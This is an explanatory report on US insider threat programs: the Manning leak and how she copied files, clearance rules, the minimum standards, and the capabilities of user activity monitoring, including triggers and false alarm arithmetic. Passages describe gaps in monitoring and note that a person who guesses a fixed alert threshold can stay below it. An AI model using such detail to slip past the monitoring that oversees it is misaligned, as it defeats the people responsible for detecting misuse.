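# Insider threat programs and user activity monitoring on US classified networks

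## How people get access to US secrets, and what the Manning leak exposed

An insider threat program is the office and procedures an organization uses to watch for harm from people it trusts. In US national security, an "insider" is anyone with authorized access to government or contractor people, facilities, information, equipment, networks or systems. The program gathers security, personnel and network data on these people, assesses it and acts on the results. Its most intrusive part is user activity monitoring (UAM), which records what an identified person does on a device, including keystrokes, screens and the contents of files. Since 2011 every federal agency that uses classified computer networks has had to run an insider threat program, and since 2016 so have private companies with classified contracts. An AI company that takes on classified work would have to work out how far the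 same monitoring applies to its own staff.

The duty followed a leak by Chelsea Manning (then Bradley Manning), a junior Army analyst in Iraq. In late 2009 and the first half of 2010, she copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network, and the Army learned of it only after she told a stranger online. She had authorized access to the network through the clearance and account her job required.

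### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The government classifies information by the harm its release would do. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) gives three levels. Unauthorized disclosure of confidential information would cause "damage" to national security, disclosure of secret information "serious damage", and disclosure of top secret information "exceptionally grave damage". Some material carries further restrictions. Sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, is the main example, and special access programs are another.

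A security clearance is a federal agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. To see a particular document, the person must also have a "need to know", meaning the job requires the information, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, because an agency has to sponsor them for a specific position. Investigators then look into the person's background, and officials decide on eligibility. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

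Employees of private contractors go through the same process, but the government must first find their company eligible, a decision called a facility clearance. An agency then sponsors the employees whose work requires classified access. Once they have the clearance, the signed agreement and a task that calls for the information, they can get accounts on a classified network. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. It also oversees how contractors handle secrets on an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

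Vetting continues after a person gets a clearance. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every few years, but in the early 2020s they moved to continuous vetting. Automated checks now run against public and government records, and an alert, such as one for an arrest, prompts a closer look. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the interagency body that runs the reform, cites DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting reveals problem behavior about three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones. It produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. These checks cover a person's record and general conduct, so agencies still need another way to know what the person does at a classified terminal.

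### How many people hold clearances

The US government's "national security population" was about 5.4 million people on October 1, 2022, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), and about 5 million of them worked for the Pentagon or its contractors. The total includes people eligible for a sensitive position as well as people eligible for access to classified information.

Eligibility also differs from access. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance system, counted 4,243,937 eligible people on October 1, 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning officials had briefed them into classified information. The rest held eligibility without access, often because a military post might suddenly require it.

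Newer figures exist for the Pentagon alone. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs read the official charts as showing roughly 5.5 million people eligible for access by early fiscal 2026, with the number who currently have access steady at 2.2 to 2.4 million. In its metrics for the third quarter of that fiscal year, the Performance Accountability Council attributed continuing growth to a surge in military and law enforcement hiring. The council's series leaves out four intelligence agencies and includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, so it is not directly comparable with the older totals.

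None of these numbers is reliable to the last digit. When GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies, it found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. The government had an even less accurate idea of the total around the time of Manning's leak. In 2009, GAO told Congress that about 2.4 million people held clearances, excluding some who worked in intelligence. The first official count, which the Federation of American Scientists reported, was 4,266,091 as of October 1, 2010.

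### A classified internet

A classified network is a computer network approved to carry information at a given classification level. Manning's case involved the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), which the Pentagon built in the mid-1990s for material up to the secret level. Top secret intelligence travels on a separate system, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS).

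After the leak, the Pentagon's chief information officer and one of its senior intelligence officials described SIPRNet to the Senate in *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), comparing it to an internet for secrets. The network linked about 2,000 Defense Department locations and between 400,000 and 500,000 of the department's users. Guards and locks protected each connection, and encryption kept the traffic separate from other networks. Each organization chose which of its files to make visible, and a search returned links to any file on any connected agency's network that the user had permission to open. This allowed an Army analyst at a base near Baghdad to read State Department cables.

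### What Manning did

The 2018 Army appeals court opinion in *United States v. Manning*, reproduced on FindLaw, sets out the facts. Manning joined the Army in 2007 and trained as an intelligence analyst. She got a clearance, then a higher one that covered compartmented information, and signed two nondisclosure agreements in 2008. That June, she made a slide show on operations security that ended with a warning against posting classified information on the internet.

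Manning arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer in October 2009. Her job included downloading reports of military incidents in bulk and plotting them on maps. The court described her as an excellent analyst for her rank. To use SIPRNet, she had agreed to a policy that barred unauthorized software and any use outside official purposes. During 2009 she began visiting WikiLeaks, a website that published secret documents from anonymous sources, and searching government databases for items that WikiLeaks said it wanted.

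Manning used much the same method for each batch. She copied incident reports from the Iraq and Afghanistan databases to a compact disc in the secure room where she worked. She then carried the disc to her quarters, loaded the files onto her own laptop and moved them to a memory card. She uploaded them to WikiLeaks in January 2010 while on leave in Maryland. Back in Iraq, she took a diplomatic cable from the US embassy in Reykjavik and then a video of a helicopter attack. In March she asked Julian Assange, the head of WikiLeaks, for help browsing SIPRNet anonymously. That month she also sent WikiLeaks about 700 assessments of Guantanamo detainees, a file on an airstrike investigation, and an Army counterintelligence report that described the group as a security threat.

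Manning took most of the diplomatic cables next. In late March she put Wget, a free program that downloads files in bulk, on her SIPRNet workstation and used it to download cables from the State Department's database. Forensic evidence indicated that she downloaded about 250,000. One large file was corrupted and she could not upload everything; her guilty plea on this point covered more than 75 cables. Counts of the whole leak therefore depend on whether they cover what she took, what she sent or what WikiLeaks published. Miles (2011), in *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*, gave more than 90,000 documents for the first big release in summer 2010. Takai and Ferguson gave 400,000 for the Iraq logs that appeared that October. Courthouse News reported from her trial that Manning admitted to leaking more than 700,000 files.

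Investigators found Manning through a tip, not an alarm. On May 20, 2010, she began chatting online with Adrian Lamo, a hacker she did not know, and told him what she had done. She said she had carried in a rewritable disc labeled as pop music, erased the songs and written compressed data in their place. She wrote that nobody suspected anything because everyone in the room brought discs in and out. Lamo reported her to law enforcement on May 25, and the Army confined her about five days later. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years, but President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017 to time served plus 120 days.

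Manning argued on appeal that she could not have "exceeded" her authorized access to a computer, since she was allowed to open the cables. The appeals court upheld her conviction on that charge because she had used Wget to bypass the State Department's portal and download files directly from the server. The judges wrote that the case would have raised a different issue if she had clicked through the portal 75 times. Access controls on the database would have let her in either way, and only monitoring her behavior could have distinguished her from a colleague doing legitimate research.

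### The missing safeguards

Two internal studies ordered by the Secretary of Defense in August 2010 found that forward units relied too heavily on removable media. This was the easiest gap to close. By March 2011, Takai and Ferguson testified, the Pentagon had disabled writing to discs and drives on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet machines. The exceptions were under strict controls, such as designated kiosks that required two people to operate. On most machines, security software blocked writing and reported any attempt to get around the block.

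Tying actions to a person was harder, because much of the data on SIPRNet had little or no access control. Sites that did control access relied mostly on passwords, which are laborious to manage by the thousand. The remedy was a smart card carrying a cryptographic credential, which would let a system identify the person requesting a file. The Pentagon planned to issue 500,000 cards by the end of 2012 and to have all SIPRNet web servers require them by mid-2013. In Manning's case, that link depended on forensic work after the leak. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Army investigator David Shaver testified at a hearing in December 2011 that he had found more than 10,000 cables on her work computer. This was the government's first hard evidence tying her to the material.

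Shaver later testified at the trial that logs showed more than 149,000 connections to a military server in a single day, according to Courthouse News. When the judge asked whether anyone could manage that without special software, he said, "Maybe if they were really dedicated, ma'am." The activity was conspicuous in the logs, but nobody acted on it while the copying went on. The Pentagon's studies found only "limited capability" to detect and monitor anomalous behavior on classified networks.

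Takai and Ferguson favored a fix from the National Security Agency, a program that used the machines' existing audit functions and passed selected suspicious events to network operators. The records were largely available already, but the network lacked a way to pick out the few that mattered and a person assigned to look at them. Commercial monitoring tools could do far more, but they were expensive to run even on small, uniform networks, and the Army was only starting to test one. In written answers that the Federation of American Scientists (2012) published, the same two officials reported that military commands were now monitoring SIPRNet for anomalies and that users' mere knowledge of this would deter "willful mischief".

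Better access control alone would probably not have been enough. Takai and Ferguson conceded that it could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but that an intelligence analyst, as Manning was, would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job. The main argument for user activity monitoring is that if the people with the widest access must keep it, the remaining defense is to watch how they use it.

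### Sharing after 2001, and the review

The network was deliberately open. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had exposed how little agencies told one another, and the reforms that followed pushed them to share more. Ferguson told the senators that "we took a risk" in opening databases so that military forces could reach into any of them, according to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011). Need-to-know had once meant that somebody decided whether a particular person should see a particular file. By 2010, people with a clearance could search much of SIPRNet without anyone making that decision.

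Few people wanted to return fully to the old limits on sharing. Senators at the same hearing warned against hoarding information again, and the Markle Task Force, a private group whose earlier proposals had favored wider sharing, argued in written testimony that the leak was no reason to share less counterterrorism information. Serbu, a reporter for Federal News Radio, wrote that intelligence and State Department officials told the senators that data sharing had continued, but that they now saw a need to limit it to people whose jobs required it. That limit would meaningfully narrow sharing, and it leaves open who decides what a job requires. An analyst looking for a connection nobody has noticed cannot always say in advance which files will contain it.

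Meanwhile, after the first WikiLeaks releases, the White House's National Security Staff formed an interagency committee to review how the whole government handled classified information. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* of October 2011, its guiding principles included preserving the progress made in information sharing since 2001 and respecting privacy and civil liberties. The committee proposed a new oversight structure, which President Obama adopted that month in Executive Order 13587. The order made insider threat programs compulsory for agencies that use classified networks.

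Before the order, agencies had already cut the number of users allowed to write to removable media, and they were strengthening log-ins and tying access to people's roles. They had made less progress on auditing, where Manning's 149,000 connections had gone unnoticed, and were still planning the policy and standards.

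## What an insider threat program is required to do

President Obama issued the National Insider Threat Policy and the Minimum Standards on November 21, 2012, about six weeks after the deadline in his order. The policy defines terms and assigns general duties, and the standards list what every agency's program must have. Both appear in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*.

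### What counts as an insider threat

Under the policy, an insider is any person with authorized access to a US government resource. An insider threat is the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security. The harm can come through espionage, terrorism, the unauthorized disclosure of national security information, or "the loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities".

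The term "insider threat" covers more than spies and leakers. An employee can be an insider threat by opening a forged email and unwittingly letting an intruder into a network, or by wrecking equipment without revealing a secret. Obama's covering memorandum also mentions violent acts against the government. This breadth affects what programs collect. Counterintelligence files might be enough to look for disloyalty, but an office that must also anticipate carelessness and violence has a reason to ask for personnel records.

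The policy's definition of an insider covers even a park ranger with the keys to a government truck, but the rules on training and signed monitoring agreements apply only to cleared employees. "Employee" here includes members of the armed forces, consultants, grantees and contractors, but not the President or Vice President. Contractors also have their own separate rules. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), a program must protect classified information in every form, including paper documents and other material that never touches a network.

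### Who is responsible

The White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011) divides the work among agency heads, who do most of it, and three central bodies. The head of any agency that operates or uses classified networks must set up an insider threat program, report each year on the agency's compliance, let outside assessors check that compliance, and appoint a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information.

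Those yearly reports go to a Steering Committee co-chaired by senior officials from the White House budget office and the National Security Staff. Its members come from the main security departments, the CIA, ODNI and the office that oversees classification. The committee sets government-wide goals and reports to the President at least once a year on successes and failures. It refers disputes it cannot settle to the deputies of the National Security Council.

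The Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Security Agency are jointly responsible for technical rules as the Executive Agent. They work with the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body whose directives also define user activity monitoring, to develop standards for protecting classified systems. They also assess whether agencies follow those standards.

The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) wrote the insider threat policy and the Minimum Standards, which bind the executive branch. It also advises agencies and independently assesses their programs. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence co-chair it. Under the order, its staff come from the FBI, the national counterintelligence office and other agencies.

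The task force has little power to compel anyone. It must consult an agency's head before examining that agency's facilities or systems, and it reports its findings to the Steering Committee. The order sets no penalty for an agency that falls short. It makes its requirements subject to available funding and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

### The 26 minimum standards

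An agency complies by meeting 26 separate standards. NITTF's guide sorts them into six groups and describes what assessors look for in each.

Seven standards apply to the senior official whom the agency head appoints to lead the program. This person recommends a budget, writes an agency policy for the head to approve, and submits a plan and then annual reports on progress, risks and obstacles. The official must consult the agency's lawyers and its civil liberties and privacy staff, restrict who can see the program's records, set rules for keeping them, and arrange for other officials to review the program. The official needs enough rank to persuade other offices to share their data, and assessors look for someone who can deal with the heads of those offices as a peer. Several agencies with mature programs give the job to the executive who already runs security or counterintelligence.

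Under the Privacy Act, programs that keep files on named employees must also publish a notice in the Federal Register describing the kinds of records they hold and how they use them. Employees can learn from the notice in general terms what a program collects, but finding out what it has collected about them is harder because a number of agencies have claimed exemptions from parts of the act.

Five standards require the program's own staff to be trained in the basics of counterintelligence and security, the agency's procedures for responding to a concern, the law on handling records, the rules on privacy and civil liberties, and the duty to refer certain cases to the FBI. NITTF does not prescribe a curriculum, schedule or certificate. Its three-day course, offered about four times a year, does not satisfy the standards by itself. Some programs consist of one dedicated manager and a working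 group, while others have dozens of officers.

Access to other offices' records takes up four standards, and this access does most to separate the program from a computer-security office. Agency heads must direct their security, counterintelligence, network and personnel offices to give the program regular and timely access, electronically if possible. The list of records is long:

- Security and counterintelligence offices provide polygraph reports, records of who entered which building, travel records, reports of foreign contacts and financial disclosures.
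- Network offices provide usernames and aliases, audit data, print logs and records of unauthorized removable media.
- Personnel offices provide payroll and voucher files, disciplinary files, requests to take outside work and personal contact records.

The guide also suggests records that the standards do not name. Its list of useful personnel records includes complaints about lateness, wage garnishments, substance abuse and mental health records, and equal opportunity complaints. Once a program has organized its internal data, it can consider border crossings, credit reports, arrests, bankruptcies and some social media. Agencies do not have to collect any of this, and privacy and personnel laws limit what they may share.

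More data can help an employee under suspicion, since a record of a recent transfer may explain odd behavior and end the matter. But some of the suggestions are troubling, such as the use of equal opportunity complaints. These are typically allegations of discrimination, and a program that treated one as a sign of grievance would be penalizing the employee for making it.

The program may need a specific request from the senior official to see the most sensitive files, including material from inspectors general, law enforcement and special access programs. Some agencies have named a higher official to decide on access if, for example, the inspector general or the employee assistance office refuses.

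Four more standards concern monitoring. A program must be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks and must restrict the results to people who need to see them. When an agency uses a classified network that another agency runs, as many do, a written agreement must set out what the operator will look for and how it will report suspicious behavior to the user's agency.

Agencies often misunderstand this division of labor, according to NITTF. Some assume that whoever supplies the connection also does the monitoring, but an agency that supplies only the connection may be unable to see the machines at either end. Those machines go unmonitored if each agency believes the other is monitoring them. The agency with the administrative rights to install monitoring software is responsible for the monitoring.

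The last two monitoring standards require agencies to tell employees about monitoring. All cleared employees must sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor their activity on any of its networks, classified or unclassified, and use what it finds against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Banners on both kinds of network repeat the warning. Employees thus accept more monitoring than the Minimum Standards require, since the standards make monitoring compulsory only on classified networks.

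Three standards cover the wider workforce. Cleared employees must take awareness training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access, and then every year. The training covers how adversaries recruit insiders, what the warning signs are, and how to report them. The agency must verify that everyone finishes it, and must run an internal website with a secure way to report concerns. Assessors do not count a channel as secure if counterintelligence or law enforcement staff outside the program can read the reports, but the channel does not have to be anonymous. NITTF told agencies that had no course of their own by September 2015 to use a Defense Department course that takes about 30 minutes.

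The case for training is that, after espionage arrests, some coworkers have admitted noticing suspicious conduct but not reporting it because they thought it too minor, did not want to be a "snitch", or did not know whom to tell. Training might have helped less in Manning's unit, where carrying discs in and out looked normal.

The remaining three standards require each agency to have a central capability to gather and assess the information, written procedures for responding, and a record of every matter and what the program did about it. Agencies gather the information centrally because a large print job, an unreported trip and a disciplinary letter may each look harmless to the office that holds the record. Larger programs do this work in a "hub" with software that correlates the incoming data, but an agency can also meet the standard with a working group whose members bring paper files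 to a meeting. Two compliant programs can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to detect a problem.

### How a concern moves through a program

Suppose an analyst stays late and prints several hundred classified pages about a country outside her assignment. The insider threat program could learn of it in several ways. Monitoring software might raise an alert based on a trigger, which is a rule that matches certain activity, such as unusually large print jobs. The network office might refer the event to the program because it crosses a threshold the two offices had agreed on. Or a colleague might report it through the internal website.

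A hub employee would first check that the event was real and look for an innocent explanation. If the personnel file showed that the analyst had changed assignments that week, the employee would probably note this in the program's records and close the matter. If travel data showed a foreign trip the analyst had never reported, the employee would become more concerned.

When a concern reaches a set threshold, some programs open a preliminary inquiry. Program staff may run the inquiry themselves or pass it to trained investigators elsewhere in the agency. The procedures must protect whistleblowers and the employee's civil liberties, and must avoid tainting evidence that a prosecutor might need.

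At an interview, the analyst would usually receive a Garrity warning, named after a 1967 Supreme Court decision. The warning tells employees that the interview is voluntary and that the agency will not discipline them solely for refusing to answer. Anything they say can be used as evidence in criminal or administrative proceedings, and their silence may be considered in an administrative case.

If the inquiry found a security violation but no sign of disloyalty, the hub would refer the matter to the security or personnel office. If the analyst were in personal trouble, the employee assistance office might be a better choice. The hub would send evidence of a crime to investigators with the authority to pursue it. Most programs then follow the case to its outcome, partly to improve their methods.

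Much of this sequence is common practice that the guide recommends but does not require. The agency must have written procedures, manage responses centrally, document them and resolve each matter in a "timely" way. There is no government-wide deadline, although most programs set their own.

### When the FBI takes over

Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995 requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately if they have information from any source that someone is disclosing, or may have disclosed, classified information without authorization to a foreign power or its agent. Because a possible disclosure is enough, if the hub learned that the analyst had probably given her printouts to a foreign official, it would have to call the FBI without waiting to finish its own inquiry.

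The duty to refer a case depends on who receives the secret. A leak to a newspaper does not trigger it by itself, even if the leak does more damage than a disclosure to a foreign government. Other laws and agency policies may still require a referral to the Justice Department, military investigators or an inspector general.

Once the FBI has the case, it can use tools that the agency may lack, including surveillance teams, foreign intelligence surveillance warrants, and national security letters, which demand certain records without a judge's prior approval. A counterintelligence investigation examines a suspected link to a foreign power or terrorist group and may aim to disrupt or exploit that link. An insider threat program looks for unusual conduct within a trusted workforce, whatever the cause. Agencies distinguish between the two in different ways. Some use the word "investigation" only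 for work by bodies with law enforcement powers. In others, the agency head can order an investigation, though the FBI may take precedence.

An insider threat program uses some of the same data as ordinary cybersecurity. Network staff use enterprise audit, the routine logging of events such as logins and file access, to check that a system's controls work. The insider threat program combines those logs with personnel and security records about the user.

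An insider threat program also has to treat network staff as possible threats. Many are privileged users, who can change systems or open data that other people cannot reach. NITTF therefore advises programs to keep the details of their monitoring plans from the chief information officer's staff, even though that staff will install the software.

NITTF suggests that agencies reassure employees that the programs monitor anomalous behavior, not people. This is a fair description of how many cases start, with an automated rule that applies to everyone, but it is misleading about the rest of the process. The official definition of user activity monitoring covers recording what an individual does at any time, and a hub that receives an alert then gathers a named person's travel, pay and disciplinary records.

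### The 2018 Maturity Framework

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (2018) encourages programs to do more than the minimum and describes 19 features of an advanced program. The biggest change would extend monitoring to all government devices and systems on networks that cleared staff can use, including unclassified ones. Many programs had found that activity on unclassified systems helped them interpret what they saw on classified ones.

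An advanced program would also use software to establish a baseline of normal activity and identify departures from it, and behavioral science to refine the warning signs. It would score risk based on behavior and workplace factors to help find possible threats and choose a response. All employees, cleared or not, would receive awareness training. Programs would agree to exchange information about insiders who concern more than one agency. Under an element nicknamed "watch the watcher", someone independent would monitor and audit the program's own staff, who have access to a great deal of damaging information about their colleagues.

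None of these elements is binding. According to the NITTF's FAQ, agencies may choose the ones that suit them, with no deadline and no formal assessment, though assessors will note which ones a program has adopted. The task force argued that new uniform standards would have been a "one-size-fits-some solution". It also acknowledged that in 2018 many agencies were still working to meet the minimum standards set in 2012.

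Flexibility makes sense because agencies range from the Pentagon to small offices with a few cleared employees. But it makes safeguards optional along with surveillance. An agency can adopt risk scoring without independent audits of the people who use it, leaving only the minimum rules on restricted access and periodic review.

Formal assessments have also checked whether a program has the required parts, which does not establish that it can catch anyone. In 2018 the task force promised to add measures of effectiveness over time. By the time of its 2024 guide, it had assessed the progress of more than 97 departments and agencies and still described getting all of them to the minimum as "just the first step".

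### The task force after the cuts

NITTF operates within the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of ODNI that coordinates government work against foreign spies. ODNI has shrunk considerably since 2025. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to cut the workforce by nearly half before the fiscal year ended. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), she boasted that she had cut the staff by 40 percent.

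The plan did not abolish the counterintelligence center. ODNI justified closing a separate office on foreign influence partly by saying that the center already did some of the same work. But a former senior official told Defense One that a reorganization had cut the center's leadership from six senior directors and assistant directors to one acting director (*ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers*). Other current and former officials expected further cuts. They said that only Congress could close the center, but that the administration could severely weaken it without a vote.

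Gabbard left in June 2026, and the cuts continued under the acting director, Bill Pulte. He began by firing six people and sending 45 borrowed staff back to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. Returning borrowed staff could especially affect NITTF, because the 2011 order expects other agencies to lend it people. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* that on July 28 Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of terminations, without disclosing how many employees it affected.

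It is unclear how much the recent cuts affected the National Insider Threat Task Force. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that neither Pulte nor the White House had publicly detailed them. A secondhand account, The Truth International's *Cuts at national intelligence agency spark concern over counterterrorism operations and oversight*, named the counterintelligence center as one of two units expected to suffer most. That account is weak evidence because it also reported that hundreds of employees faced dismissal in Pulte's first days, far more than CBS News counted. The task force's web page, now on ODNI's archive site, has a heading for 2026 training courses, but its latest dated announcement is from 2024. The task force probably still exists, but the size of its staff is unknown.

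The order and the standards bind agencies whatever the size of the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), and each agency pays for its own program. A weaker NITTF would offer less training and advice, and would probably carry out fewer independent assessments. That would leave agencies' own reports as the main evidence of whether they comply.

The FBI, which receives Section 811 referrals and provides some of the task force's staff, has also made cuts. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, attributed the losses in the bureau's counterintelligence squads to the administration's focus on violent crime and immigration. Agencies must still tell the FBI immediately if they suspect an employee of passing secrets to a foreign government, but it now has fewer specialists to take these cases.

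## What user activity monitoring records

User activity monitoring gives an insider threat program its most detailed view of what an employee does at work. The software can record what the employee types and which document is open at the time, whereas personnel and travel files may show a reprimand or an unreported trip.

The main technical rules are in the Committee on National Security Systems' Directive 504, dated February 4, 2014. The government has not released the directive to the public, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal*, so outsiders know it only through documents that quote or summarize it. *NITTF Technical* lists a 2016 revision with a new annex on privileged users, and the Department of Defense's *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024) cites a September 2021 version.

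### The definition

The National Insider Threat Task Force's 2018 technical bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* quotes the directive's definition of user activity monitoring as the "technical capability to observe and record the actions and activities of an individual". The capability must work "at any time" and on "any device" that accesses US government information, and it is used to detect insider threats and support authorized investigations. NIST's glossary entry *user activity monitoring* takes nearly identical wording from a 2022 government glossary, so the definition has probably stayed largely the same through the revisions.

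The words "an individual" mean that the records have to link conduct to a specific person. A log of activity on a shared administrator account would not be enough if six people knew the password.

"At any time" means that an agency does not have to suspect someone before it can record them. But the definition describes a capability, so it does not mean that agencies record everything. The 2018 bulletin calls monitoring "continuous" collection across a whole organization, while the National Insider Threat Task Force wrote in its 2024 guide that each program sets its own criteria for monitoring. An agency could presumably log basic activity for everyone and take frequent screenshots only for people who had set off an alert.

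Assessors check a narrower set of machines than "any device" implies. They look for monitoring on every endpoint (a machine someone works at) that holds or accesses national security information, including stand-alone computers with no network connection. On a typical endpoint, a small program called an agent records what the user does and sends it to a central server, which also controls the agent's settings.

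Agencies have had difficulty monitoring all of their classified networks. The National Insider Threat Task Force's one-page chart *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021) treats monitoring at least one classified network and monitoring all of them as separate steps. According to the 2024 guide, monitoring is difficult on networks for special access programs and on sensitive mission systems. Some agencies use extra local logging there instead, which leaves some of the most closely held secrets with the least monitoring.

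### The minimum capabilities

The directive sets five minimum capabilities, and official documents agree on four of them.

Keystroke monitoring records what a user types, which can include a paragraph the user deletes before sending a message, a search term or a command. The record can be hard to interpret on its own because it does not show which window the user was typing in.

Full application content covers what passes through a program. The bulletin's examples are email, chat, and data that a user imports or exports. An ordinary mail log might show that two people exchanged a message at 3:10 p.m., but this capability would preserve the message itself and any attachment.

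Screen capture records what the user could see. It is useful when someone only reads a document, since reading produces few keystrokes and no new file. Some agencies also use tools that show a user's screen as near-live video, which the National Insider Threat Task Force recommends for resolving unusual events.

The National Insider Threat Task Force explains file shadowing, the least intuitive of the four, as the ability to track a document after its name and location have changed. If a user renames a war plan "recipes" and moves it to another folder, the program should still be able to identify it as the war plan.

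That explanation leaves unclear what agencies must build. Michael Crosland, an executive at the monitoring company DTEX Systems, complained in Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025) that the term remains open to interpretation. He wants file shadowing to include a file's full history, including everyone who created or modified it, and an alert when someone outside the file's usual readers opens it. DTEX sells tools for this work and would benefit from a stricter rule. The ambiguity is still a problem, because two agencies could both report having file shadowing and be able to reconstruct very different amounts of a file's history.

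The official texts differ on the fifth capability. The 2018 bulletin lists attribution, meaning that the agency must be able to tie the data it collects to a specific user. The 2024 guide instead lists the ability to set triggers and alerts based on user activity. DTEX's product page, *CNSSD 504 Requirements Mapping*, lists the same five capabilities as the bulletin. The 2021 revision of the directive may have changed the list, or the guide may summarize it loosely. A working program needs both attribution and alerts, because an alert cannot start an inquiry if it leads to no identifiable person, and attributable records are of little use for detection unless a rule or analyst searches them.

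Agencies can meet these requirements with one product or several. According to the guide, most use a single commercial tool, but some combine security logs, forensic software and programs that block data from leaving the network. A combination complies if the agency can bring the data together, apply triggers to it and detect anomalies with the fidelity the directive requires.

DTEX says the directive requires agencies to keep the data for at least five years and that its product collects about 5 megabytes of metadata per user per day. At 250 working days a year, that would come to 6.25 gigabytes per person over five years, or 625 terabytes for 100,000 people. Metadata describes activity without reproducing it, so screenshots and file contents would add to the total.

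### How it differs from enterprise audit

Every system that holds national security information must also have enterprise audit, the ordinary logging of system events. The government's list of events to log, reproduced by the National Insider Threat Task Force, includes logins, printing, writes to external drives, the use of special privileges, and the creation, opening, modification and deletion of files. It also includes events that point to a violation, such as an unauthorized program or an attempt to switch off the logging.

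Suppose an engineer opens a folder of 4,000 secret test reports on a classified network. She runs a short script that renames them as routine maintenance logs, then copies them to an external drive. Weeks later, an investigator asks what happened. If both systems worked as officially described, they would hold roughly the following records.

| Question | Enterprise audit | User activity monitoring |
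|---|---|---|
| Who was logged in, and when? | The account, the login time and the time of each event | The same, with the activity tied to the engineer |
| What happened to the files? | Thousands of entries for files opened, changed or created, and for writes to the drive | A trail from each report's old name and location to its new ones |
| What was in them? | Usually only names and locations | The content of the files she exported |
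| How did she do it? | Perhaps an entry for an unauthorized program | The commands she typed and images of her screen |
| Why did she do it? | Nothing direct | Any emails or chats in which she discussed the copying |

Enterprise audit could be enough to catch her. Several thousand writes to an external drive in one afternoon would stand out, as Manning's downloads would have if anyone had been looking. The logs would be less useful for establishing what she took, because the investigator would have to match 4,000 new file names to the old ones. The official list does not mention renaming, which may appear as a modification or as a deletion and a creation, depending on the system.

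User activity monitoring could also clear an employee suspected of wrongdoing because she moved and renamed reports. The audit entries would look the same whether or not she had a legitimate reason, but a chat message might show that her supervisor had asked her to move the reports to a new archive and rename them to fit its filing system.

User activity monitoring records overlap with audit logs, and agencies often confuse the two. The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) concedes that thorough analysis of audit logs can replicate much of what user activity monitoring does, but it does not accept the logs as a substitute because they normally lack keystrokes, screenshots and file contents. *NITTF Directives & Advisories* lists the task force's memorandum clarifying the difference among the documents closed to the public.

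### Triggers and false alarms

Nobody could read everything the software collects, so programs rely on triggers to raise alerts. A simple trigger might fire when a user copies more than 500 files to an external drive within an hour.

That rule would flag the engineer, but also a technician making a backup. The program could exempt technicians, but it would then miss suspicious copying by the people with the widest access. Someone who knows or guesses a fixed threshold can also stay under it by copying 400 files an hour. The National Insider Threat Task Force therefore encourages programs to test their triggers statistically and drop the ones that do not work. Agency lawyers should check that triggers are legal.

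An alternative to fixed limits is to compare people with their own past behavior or with colleagues in similar jobs. This might flag someone who copies files slowly enough to stay under a fixed limit. It would also flag people who have changed assignments, and it could miss someone who had been taking files since their first week. The 2018 bulletin says agencies should feed monitoring data into a system that can identify anomalous behavior. Crosland wrote in Nextgov that the directive leaves anomaly detection and behavioral baselines optional, and he wants both made mandatory.

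Even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms, because real cases are so rare. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any agency. Suppose an agency monitors 100,000 people, and on each working day its triggers wrongly flag 0.1 percent of them:

100,000 users × 0.001 × 250 working days = 25,000 false alerts a year

Suppose also that the agency has two real cases a year and that the triggers catch both. The triggers flag only 0.1 percent of innocent users on any given day, but analysts still have to find two true alerts among the year's 25,002, or about 1 in 12,500.

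Reviewing 25,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 6,250 hours, a manageable workload for between three and four full-time analysts over a year. Keeping those analysts attentive is harder, since one could close alerts for years without seeing a real case and might come to treat the next alert as routine.

Stricter triggers that cut the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would still produce 2,500 false alerts, and they might miss one of the two real cases. The 0.1 percent rate also has to cover all of the agency's triggers combined. If the agency ran 20 triggers and each misfired at that rate, there would be 500,000 false alerts.

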